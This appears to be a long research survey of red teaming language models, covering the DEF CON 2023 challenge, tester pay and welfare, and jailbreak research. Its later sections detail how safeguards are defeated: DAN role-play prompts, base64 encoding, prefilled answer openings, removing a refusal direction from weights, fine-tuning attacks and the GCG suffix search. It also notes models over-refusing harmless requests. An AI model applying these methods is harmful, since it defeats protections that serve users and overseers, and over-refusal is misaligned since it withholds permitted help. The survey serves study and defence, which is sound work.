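In August 2023, 2,244 visitors to the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas attacked eight models over two and a half days. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 challenges, and the winners got a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, by one of the organisers, adds that the contestants did not know whose model they were attacking. The organisers had agreed with the companies to wait six months before disclosing the findings.

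Contestants were best at getting models to make false statements. ITPro Today reported that graders accepted 76% of submissions for faulty mathematics and 61% for false geography, but only 20% for getting a model to excuse human rights violations. More than half of the submissions succeeded in challenges such as extracting a hidden credit card number. These percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, or even in the contest, because contestants held more than 17,000 conversations but submitted only 2,702 results, presumably the ones they thought had worked.

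The most reliable approach was to build a mistake into the question. One contestant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the model wrote about Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore, though Qatar is not a significant producer. An ordinary user could make the same mistake without intending an attack. By contrast, telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 tries.

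Accounts differ on how well role-play worked. ITPro Today reported that the models mostly resisted familiar versions, such as pretending to be a kindly grandmother. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role-play and story-writing among the most successful strategies. Both could be right if the models had learned to refuse the best-known characters but not new ones.

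The six-month delay gave the companies time to fix their models, but it is hard to tell from the published data what needed fixing. The data do not identify which company's model gave each answer, and some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra layers of safeguards. Singh and colleagues, who observed three public exercises and interviewed 26 people, value such events mainly for teaching the public how models fail. They object that the public can test only finished systems and has no say in those still under development.

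### Microsoft's tests of its own products

Microsoft's permanent red team attacks the company's models and the products built on them. It carried out more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise fitting the attack to the target. Large models can often read instructions written in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, so a red team should check whether requests disguised this way get through. The test is unnecessary for a small model that cannot decode base64.

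Some of the operations looked mainly for problems other than forbidden text. In one, the team jailbroke a model into playing a scammer and connected it to speech recognition and a synthetic voice so it could talk to a victim. In another, testers asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss without specifying their sexes, generated 50 images per prompt, and counted by hand how often the model drew men and women.

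Only one of the five case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe ends with a repair. Engineers updated the outdated video component mentioned earlier and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. This was the only conventional software flaw of the five, which may explain why it was repaired. Such flaws can usually be reproduced and explained, whereas a team that gets a harmful reply from a model often can't tell why it happened or which other prompts would have the same effect.

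### Who attacks, and what they are paid for

*GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that most of OpenAI's testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It adds that choosing them for research or industry experience probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Anthropic's crowdworkers were about twice as likely as other Americans to have a degree, and about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming, and more than half had less than a year's experience of it.

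Some organisers recruit for backgrounds that company teams lack. *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (Shivaram, 2023) describes participants at DEF CON who had come from Tulsa, Oklahoma, with a group called Black Tech Street. Another Tulsan, the founder of a technology company, was elated when a model produced blatant racism, because she had been looking for it. Judges need the right background too. At a rehearsal at Howard University, the organiser who wrote AI Village's account lacked the cultural knowledge to grade several submissions.

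Singapore's government held a red teaming challenge in November 2024 because most red teaming had a Western focus, according to the University of Tokyo's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2024). For *Going PLACES* (2026), students in the Global South attacked image generators, and the researchers sent monthly feedback to the students' supervisors. The feedback discouraged familiar tricks, such as asking for "red paint" or "crimson liquid" instead of blood, and gave examples of prompts that might expose regional harms. One asked for a picture of Jawaharlal Nehru showing love and respect towards Indira Gandhi. She was his daughter, and a model that lacked this information could presumably draw them as a couple.

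Pay also affects what testers look for. Most of Anthropic's workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more per hour by working fast. Some reused a template that asked for an insult for some group starting with some letter, and changed only the group and the letter. Dinan and colleagues gave points for successes but did not tie pay to them. Paying for each success would reward effective attacks, but it could also encourage testers to repeat what has already worked. It also requires someone to define success. When AI Village announced its 2024 contest, it noted that some bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, left out the hardest harms, and it knew of none that had tried paying for reports of bias. Prize competitions on agents, covered later, have clearer goals.

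### How instructions steer the search

Anthropic trained its models partly on computer code, but none of the 38,961 attacks asked for harmful code. The workers' instructions suggested some topics but did not mention code. The workers also missed role-play attacks, which Anthropic's staff found in their own informal testing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of six exercises, had to rely on public reports. Companies do not disclose all their methods, so it is often hard to know what testers were looking for.

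In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. They found that instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and that some never defined harm. To measure the effect of such differences, they took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, and rewrote each to target one of three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, from a broad category such as "physical harm" to one specific danger. An attacker model then wrote 100 prompts for each of the 45 versions and refined them against five targets. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

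| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad harm / narrower type / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The kind of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of target. Switching to another kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and switching to another target by 1.31. Those factors would raise an ASR of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. More specific instructions lowered the ASR for physical harm, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions had the highest ASR.

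The results for length, examples and definitions are less certain because the researchers did not vary these separately. Whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from, so some other difference between the originals may explain the results. More importantly, the attackers were models, so the experiment does not show that people would respond to the same wording in the same way, though the missing code attacks suggest that people also stay near the topics they are given. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't establish the absence of harms that its instructions didn't cover, and they want organisers to publish the instructions or at least describe them.

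### The toll on testers

Early evidence on testers' welfare was reassuring but limited. Anthropic surveyed the workers who reviewed other people's attacks, and on a scale from 0 to 4 they rated feeling upset at 0.31 and afraid at 0.24, on average. Several called the work fun. The survey was optional and drew 49 responses from a pool of 15 people, who could skip any conversation after a preview. At DEF CON the organisers had a therapist on call, and nobody asked for one. Contestants there had 50 minutes each, and the organisers had avoided common triggers and had dropped image generators because pictures affect people more strongly. These results provide little evidence about people who do the work all day for months.

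Most of the evidence on longer exposure comes from content moderators, who remove disturbing posts from websites. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) studied moderators in the United States and abroad, using established questionnaires and, for the Americans, clinical interviews. It concluded that the job may put some workers at higher risk of mental health problems, but it did not show that the job causes them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research in which moderators who reviewed child sexual abuse material had symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress, at levels comparable to those of emergency responders.

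Red teaming may be harder than content moderation in one respect, because testers have to produce harmful material as well as read it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that a good tester needs an "antagonistic imagination", which brings its own strain, but it found little research on the psychological effects. The comparison with moderators is therefore plausible but largely untested.

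Anthropic warned its workers in detail about what they might see, told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk, and suggested breaks. It paid reviewers by the hour because professionals advised that quotas add stress, and it gave them a chat channel shared with the researchers. *Going PLACES* gave its students a list of sources of psychological help. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) draws on other jobs with similar interactions and recommends "de-roling", a routine for leaving the attacker's role after a session. It also recommends that employers present the work as a mission to protect users and offer more secure employment. Introducing a de-roling routine would cost an employer far less than giving contractors steady jobs.

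Automation reduces this exposure but does not end it. Feffer and colleagues had one model write the attacks and another judge them, but still came across accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they read a sample.

### Work that still goes to people

Attacker models are now better than people at finding many known kinds of failure, as a later section describes. Microsoft's team uses its own open-source tool, PyRIT, to generate prompts, run attacks and score replies, but Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to decide which risks matter for a product, plan attacks that combine several weaknesses, and define harms that nobody has yet listed. They also rely on specialists to judge technical answers. Models have improved a great deal since they wrote in January 2025, so the case for human judges in technical subjects may be weaker now.

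Their case for using people seems stronger where the harm depends on how someone would take a reply. Microsoft's testers have played users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or spoke of harming themselves. A reply can be accurate and break no rule, yet still make such a person feel worse. The team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests. The guidelines include examples of acceptable and risky replies and a scale for how badly each could hurt the user.

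## Jailbreaks and why safety training gives way (from 2022)

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and users soon began swapping prompts that got around its refusals. The best-known prompt told the model to play a character with no rules called DAN, short for "do anything now". Some versions gave DAN points and took a few away for each refusal. In the pancake example from the first section, a model might refuse to give the recipe when answering as itself but give it when playing DAN.

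In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and websites for trading prompts. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, which the researchers grouped by similar wording into 131 families, most of them tiny. The DAN family was the oldest and had spread the furthest. It appeared on January 8, 2023 and stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching its models against it.

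Most of the people sharing jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of 803 accounts, 79% posted only one jailbreak, but 28 kept working on theirs for more than 100 days. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and the prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens and were longest in the three months when OpenAI released updated models.

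Shen and colleagues then asked six models 390 questions, with and without 55 of the jailbreaks. The questions covered 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, answered 68.5% of the time with an average jailbreak and 99.8% with the best one. But it also answered 41% of the time without a jailbreak, because the restricted areas included legal advice and political lobbying, which models often helped with anyway. A few jailbreaks made the models less likely to answer. For example, one cast the model in a sexual role, and the model then declined to write campaign emails because they were not part of the role.

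In November 2023, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT on which 71% of the jailbreaks tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The update therefore seems to have blocked particular wordings more than the tactic behind them.

### Two causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why such prompts work.

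They call the first one competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose a user asks for the pancake recipe and tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. The model follows the instruction about the opening because it is harmless. It then continues with the recipe, because in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows a cheerful agreement.

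The second is mismatched generalisation. A model first learns from an enormous range of text. Safety training then uses far fewer and less varied examples, so it doesn't cover some of the skills the model has picked up. For example, a large model can read a request encoded in base64, but it has probably never seen an example of refusing one.

Wei and colleagues built attacks from each idea and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, which the companies had presumably trained their models to refuse. They judged every answer by hand, counting an attack as successful if the answer was on topic, even if it was inaccurate.

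| Attack | Cause it exploits | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | | 3% | 0% |
| Prescribed agreeable opening | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Same, but the opening is "Hello!" | (control) | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the usual words of refusal | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Same rules, reversed | (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | Mismatched generalisation | 34% | 38% |
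| Most popular role-play prompt | Competing objectives | 75% | 0% |
| Strongest combination of simple attacks | Both | 94% | 81% |
| Any of 28 attacks | Both | 100% | 100% |

The two controls are the best evidence for competing objectives, since they keep the form of the attack and remove only the part that is supposed to make it work. But the sample was only 32 requests, so the drop from 22% to 6% is a drop from seven successes to two. The combined attacks did about as well on another 317 requests that the researchers had not seen when designing the attacks. At least one of the best three attacks worked on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

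Claude resisted every role-play attack, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to. But it also refused a harmless request framed as role play, and the other attacks still worked on it. By contrast, the popular role-play prompt worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 97% of the time, but base64 attacks almost never did, because the model could not read base64.

Neither company had published its training data, so Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the second cause by combining attacks that a model resists individually, on the theory that safety training did not cover the combination.

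### Four classes of attack

Lin and colleagues sort jailbreaks into four classes by the ability the attacker exploits. The two causes explain some of these classes better than others.

Completion attacks exploit the first behavior a model learns, which is to continue whatever text it is given. The attacker supplies the first words of a helpful answer, a half-filled table, or examples of an assistant complying with similar requests (a later section covers prompts with very many examples). These attacks also work on models not trained to follow instructions. They work because the objective of predicting text competes with the objective of safety.

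An attacker can also hide the request among other instructions, such as writing a story within a story, keeping to an odd format, or putting together a sensitive word from pieces. These attacks mostly exploit the conflict between following instructions and declining harmful requests, but they also exploit mismatched generalisation. In one study that Lin and colleagues describe, models given the same harmful material were more willing to summarise or translate it than to answer questions about it. The researchers attributed this to safety training with too few examples of summaries and translations.

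Translating or encoding a request is the clearest case of mismatched generalisation. Developers have little safety data in languages with few written resources, and the obvious remedy is to translate some. When one team did this, the share of unsafe answers fell from 80% to 60%, but the model's usefulness score also fell, from 45% to 35%. In another team's tests, adding translated data helped least in the languages that most needed it.

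Lin and colleagues also attribute role-play jailbreaks to a gap in the coverage of safety training, because models learn to imitate all kinds of people during pretraining. Wei and colleagues instead explain DAN by competing objectives, since the prompt piles up instructions and prescribes how each answer must begin. Both explanations may be right, but Claude's results fit the first somewhat better, because training aimed at role play stopped these jailbreaks, as one would expect if the cause were a gap in coverage.

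In the last class, the attacker changes the model itself. The mildest form alters only the settings that control how randomly the software picks each token. In a study of open models cited by Lin and colleagues, varying these settings raised the success rate from 9% to more than 95%. Lin and colleagues note that developers had often done safety training with only the default settings in mind, so this too is a kind of mismatch. Neither cause explains much about attacks that edit or retrain the weights, because these remove safety training rather than work around it. Two findings about how models refuse help explain why safety training is so easy to remove.

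### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

A model's refusals tend to begin the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The opening words of a refusal account for much of the model's safety. The researchers took the version of Llama-2 from before safety training, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The harmful share fell to 2.1%. Even without safety training, the model had learned from ordinary text how a sentence with that beginning continues. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse by teaching it to produce only the first few words of a refusal, while leaving everything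 after them nearly unchanged.

To see whether real models take the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its untrained version, token by token, along the text of a harmful answer. They measured the gap at each position with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

where P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to token v as the next one, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is 0 when the models agree exactly. For both Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

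The product formula in the first section shows why this is fragile. Suppose a model gives the first token of the pancake recipe a probability of 0.001 and, once that token is in place, gives the rest a probability of 0.9. The whole recipe then has a probability of 0.0009, so the model looks safe. But if an attacker can supply the first token, the model completes the recipe with a probability of 0.9.

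Some services let users write the start of the model's answer, and anyone who runs an open model can do so. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful text 42.1% of the time, rising to 57% with 40 tokens. The same weakness helps other attacks, including the programs described in the next section, which search for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

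Ordinary safety training has little chance to correct this. People writing example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues therefore created 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns abruptly into a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on these together with harmless material.

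| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Searched-for suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model became only slightly less helpful. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time before the change and 49.5% afterwards. The suffix attack still worked on nearly one request in five, so shallowness can't fully explain the attack's success.

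These were two small models from 2023 and 2024, and developers can now make safety training reach further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard training method with one that introduces material in stages. The staged method lowered the probability of the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer 2.7 times as strongly, and its models resisted attacks better when the attacker supplied the opening of the answer.

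A model may also detect harmful text well into an answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful answers partway through with the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn, then examined the model's internal state at that point. The later the marker came, the more clearly the internal state indicated that the text was harmful. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer.

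### A direction for refusal

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of this list that determines whether a model refuses. They averaged the activations for harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

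r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. If r̂ is that direction scaled to length 1, then x · r̂ measures how far an activation x points along it, and

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

is the same activation with that component taken out. For example, let r̂ be (0.6, 0.8) and x be (5, 2). The component is 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, and removing it leaves (2.24, −1.68), which has no component along r̂ at all. Everything at right angles to r̂ stays as it was.

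A difference between two averages could easily be a by-product of refusal, so Arditi and colleagues tested whether r causes refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the component along r made the models comply with harmful requests that they had nearly always refused, and adding r to the activations made them refuse harmless ones. With r added, Gemma responded to a request for three health benefits of yoga by saying that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers also found that the nonsensical suffixes used in some jailbreaks suppress this direction.

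Anyone who has a model's weights can permanently remove its tendency to refuse by editing them, without any training or examples of harmful answers. On 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B, a Chinese open model, complied with 79.2%. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with only 22.6% when it had its default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines, but with 79.9% without that prompt, which an attacker who has the weights can also omit.

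The claim about a single direction has needed correcting. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model cannot do. Many of these directions differed considerably, with a cosine similarity between pairs of typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, which ranged from citing policy to asking for more details.

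Removing the safety direction was more selective. It nearly ended refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. A single direction therefore controls refusal well, but it doesn't fully describe how a model refuses.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two further corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for refusing from one for recognising harm, so a jailbreak may stop a model from refusing while the model still represents the request as harmful.

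The method has held up better than the theory. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) removes a single direction from four open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters to strip out their safeguards, then uses the resulting versions to measure what models lose through safety training in each language. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts the direction again in two newer models and finds that making a model answer with one letter, as in a multiple-choice test, suppresses refusal. This also fits what Qi and colleagues found about opening words, since a one-letter answer leaves no room for an apology. The result is a problem for anyone who uses multiple-choice questions to test what a model will reveal.

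### How little fine-tuning it takes

Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, usually to fit a model to a particular job. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that it could also undo safety training. The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues repeats the attack and tracks its effect step by step. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most, as one would expect if safety training had mainly affected those tokens.

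Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks, and tried a modified fine-tuning method that keeps the probabilities of the first five response tokens close to their original values.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, standard | Llama-2, modified | Gemma, standard | Gemma, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
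| Examples of a totally obedient assistant | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Both models started below 2%. Training on ordinary tasks did considerable damage to Llama-2 and hardly any to Gemma, so a harmless dataset may or may not be safe for a given model. The modified method protected both models and usually taught them the task about as well as the standard method did. It only helps when the developer runs the training, because someone who has downloaded the weights can use the standard method instead.

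A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can also screen customers' data for harmful examples. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, found a way around such screening. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 harmless examples designed to disrupt the fixed phrases models use to begin a refusal. This substantially weakened the safeguards of 16 models, including closed ones from the GPT and Gemini families. Ordinary fine-tuning did not account for the effect.

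In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) removed most safeguards from 15 open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters using a single training prompt, which asked for a fake news article that could cause panic. They used a form of reinforcement learning that developers normally use to improve a model's behaviour, but rewarded the models for complying. On a benchmark of 44 harmful categories, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B went from complying with 13% of requests to 93%, including requests about violence and other subjects far from fake news. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed.

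The training used a single prompt, but the model wrote many answers to it and a second model scored each one. Results varied by test. On another benchmark, the retrained GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on only 46% of requests, and on three others the older method of removing the refusal direction did slightly better. Retraining an image generator to produce sexual images carried over only weakly to violent ones, perhaps because the generator had never properly learned to draw them.

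The retraining also seems to have changed more than how often the model refuses. Russinovich and colleagues asked a Gemma model to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9. Its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96 after training on the one prompt. In another Gemma model, removing the part of the activations linked to refusal cut refusals from 100% to 28.6% before the retraining. Removing the retrained model's version of that part cut them only to 61.9%, so retraining had altered the refusal mechanism as well as weakening it.

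Removing a model's safeguards can also make it worse at other tasks, which would limit the danger, but the size of the loss depends on the method. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) found that one kind of fine-tuning lowered general helpfulness by 13.4% on average, while editing the weights lowered it by only 2.2%. An attacker can therefore remove the safeguards and keep most of the model's helpfulness.

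When Microsoft (2026) announced the single-prompt result, it said that safety training still reduces harm in many real products and advised teams to retest safety whenever they adapt a model. This is sound advice for a company whose changes might weaken refusals by accident, but it doesn't stop someone from removing them on purpose.

For a model with public weights, a low attack success rate on the released version measures how the model behaves when people use it unmodified. It is little evidence of what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker can cheaply strip out the refusals and delete any separate classifier. The developer can't recall or patch copies that people have already downloaded. A red team that wants to know the worst such a model could do therefore has to remove the safeguards itself and test what is left. If the result is dangerous, better refusals won't fix it,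 and the developer would have to withhold the weights or release a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

### Whether jailbreaks are unavoidable

Closed models do not have this problem, but some researchers argue that they can never be secure against jailbreaks either. The most general argument, covered in the first section, is that a long enough prompt can draw out any output the model could possibly give.

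A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a chatbot behaves like a mixture of two writers, a careful one with a starting weight of 99.9% and a reckless one with 0.1%, and the weights change with the text so far. If an attacker can find sentences that the reckless writer is twice as likely to produce, each one doubles the odds in favour of the reckless writer, which start at 1 to 999. After ten sentences the odds are 1,024 to 999, or about even. After twenty, the chatbot is reckless 99.9% of the time. If the reckless writer were a thousand times rarer at the start, the attacker would need only ten more sentences.

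This argument assumes that the chatbot weighs evidence in just this way, that every added sentence keeps helping, and that the prompt can be as long as the attacker likes. A real product limits prompt length, and training can teach a model to respond more cautiously as a conversation grows stranger. The argument also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not how long it would take to find. It applies to the model alone, while a product may also have safety classifiers. A later section covers how well those work against attackers who adapt.

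Wei and colleagues base their own argument on the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises

reward − β × D(new model ‖ old model)

where D is the KL divergence and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Without the second term, a model could earn high rewards while forgetting how to write. But the term also preserves a pull towards answering. In the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to

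old probability of y × exp(reward of y / β)

Suppose the old model would comply with a request 99% of the time and refuse 1%, and that refusing earns 10β more reward. Training then divides the odds of complying by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the new model complies 0.4% of the time. Now suppose a jailbreak makes refusal so unnatural that the old model would refuse only once in a million. With the same rewards, the new model complies 98% of the time. A bigger model trained this way would face the same conflict, so Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone can't remove it.

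In the same example, if developers trained the model on such prompts and doubled the reward gap to 20β, it would comply only 0.2% of the time. The conflict between objectives therefore becomes a problem when combined with the second cause, gaps in what safety training covers. In practice, the extra training that Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2 cut one attack's success rate from 57% to 4.5% with few drawbacks. Wei and colleagues limit their claim to existing methods, and suggest that developers might have to bring in human values from the first round of training onwards.

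On coverage, Wei and colleagues argue that each new ability gives attackers another way to hide a request. GPT-4, for example, could read base64, which GPT-3.5 could not. GPT-4 was poor at ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, but they expected that a later model might master it. But developers can also extend safety training. It now apparently covers the familiar ciphers, since fixed disguises hardly ever worked in the 2026 red team study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 mentioned earlier.

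Wei and colleagues also conclude from this argument that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it guards, a rule they call safety-capability parity. A filter that can't decode base64, for example, will pass a request that the model understands. This is a reason to doubt the small, inexpensive classifiers that developers like to run on every message, and perhaps human reviewers too, as models learn to read and write in ways that people can't easily follow. Some attacks in *Jailbroken* already used the model's advantage over its safeguards by having GPT-4 pick out the words in a request that a filter would probably notice.

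## Programs that search for attacks (from 2022)

A program can look for jailbreaks by generating candidates and scoring them. Lin and colleagues split any such search into a space, a goal and an operation. The space is the set of candidates, such as all possible prompts or all short strings that could follow a prompt. The goal determines how the program scores a candidate. The operation produces the next candidate from the earlier ones. In the pancake example, a program could search over English requests for the recipe, count a reply as a success if it gives a quantity of flour, and reword the request after each failure.

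A search program can optimize for a direct goal or a proxy. With a direct goal, a judge decides whether the target's reply is harmful. A proxy takes less compute to measure and tends to accompany success, such as the probability that the reply opens by agreeing. Direct goals are closer to what the tester wants, but every judge makes mistakes, and a long search is likely to find them. A larger judge is usually more accurate, but it slows down every step.

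### One model writes questions for another

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write test questions for another. They searched for questions that might open a conversation and draw a reply that a classifier would label offensive. In their simplest method, they gave Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and sampled continuations until they had half a million different questions. They then put these to a chatbot built on Gopher.

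The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of the questions, or 18,444 in all. Only about 2% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of a set that paid human attackers had written for an earlier study. The program therefore found many failures that an ordinary user could trigger by accident.

Perez and colleagues also tried methods that learn from earlier successes. They added successful questions to the prompt as examples, fine-tuned the attacker model on them, and trained it with reinforcement learning, using the classifier's score as the reward. Reinforcement learning drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because training had favored asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, which drew offensive replies. Milder training produced questions about as varied and effective as the human-written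 ones.

With a different attacker prompt or classifier, the same method found other failures. The chatbot repeated passages from its training data, gave out real phone numbers as its own, and talked about some groups of people more offensively than others. People can check the flagged replies for false alarms, but they won't see the harmful replies that the classifier misses.

### GCG: a search for the right suffix

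In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept the harmful request unchanged and searched for a string of 20 tokens to add after it. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs white-box access because it uses the model's gradients.

GCG's goal is a proxy. It tries to make the model begin its answer by agreeing, for example with "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes". If x is the request plus the suffix, and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of that opening, the loss is

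L(x) = −log P(t₁, …, t_H | x)

A suffix that raises the probability of the opening from one in a million to one in two lowers the loss from 13.8 to 0.7. Once the opening is in place, the model usually goes on to answer, for the reasons given in the previous section. The opening repeats the request because, if the target were only "Sure", the search might find a suffix that changes the request, such as an instruction to forget the recipe and tell a joke.

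With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even the number of ways to change a single token is large. Each of the 20 positions could take any of 31,999 other tokens, which makes 639,980 swaps, and measuring the loss for each one takes a run through the model. GCG reduces this number in three steps:

1. It computes the gradient once and, as in HotFlip, uses it to estimate the effect of every swap. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens at each position, a shortlist of 5,120 swaps.
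2. It picks 512 swaps from the shortlist at random.
3. It runs the model on each of the 512 to measure the true loss, and makes the swap with the lowest.

Each round therefore takes 512 runs instead of 639,980. A typical search of 500 rounds takes 256,000 runs instead of about 320 million.

An older method called AutoPrompt also made a shortlist and measured the results, but it chose in advance one position to change in each round. Because of this small difference, AutoPrompt got Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce an exact harmful sentence in only 3% of cases, compared with 57% for GCG with the same number of runs.

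GCG builds a suffix that works on many requests by summing the losses over 25 of them, adding each new request once the suffix works on the earlier ones. One such suffix worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama-2. Summing losses over several models also makes the suffix more likely to transfer to other models. Zou and colleagues built suffixes on small open models and tested them on commercial ones with 388 requests. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of four suffixes worked on the request. The success rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but only 2.1% for Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-4 complied with 8% of requests and the others with less than 2%.

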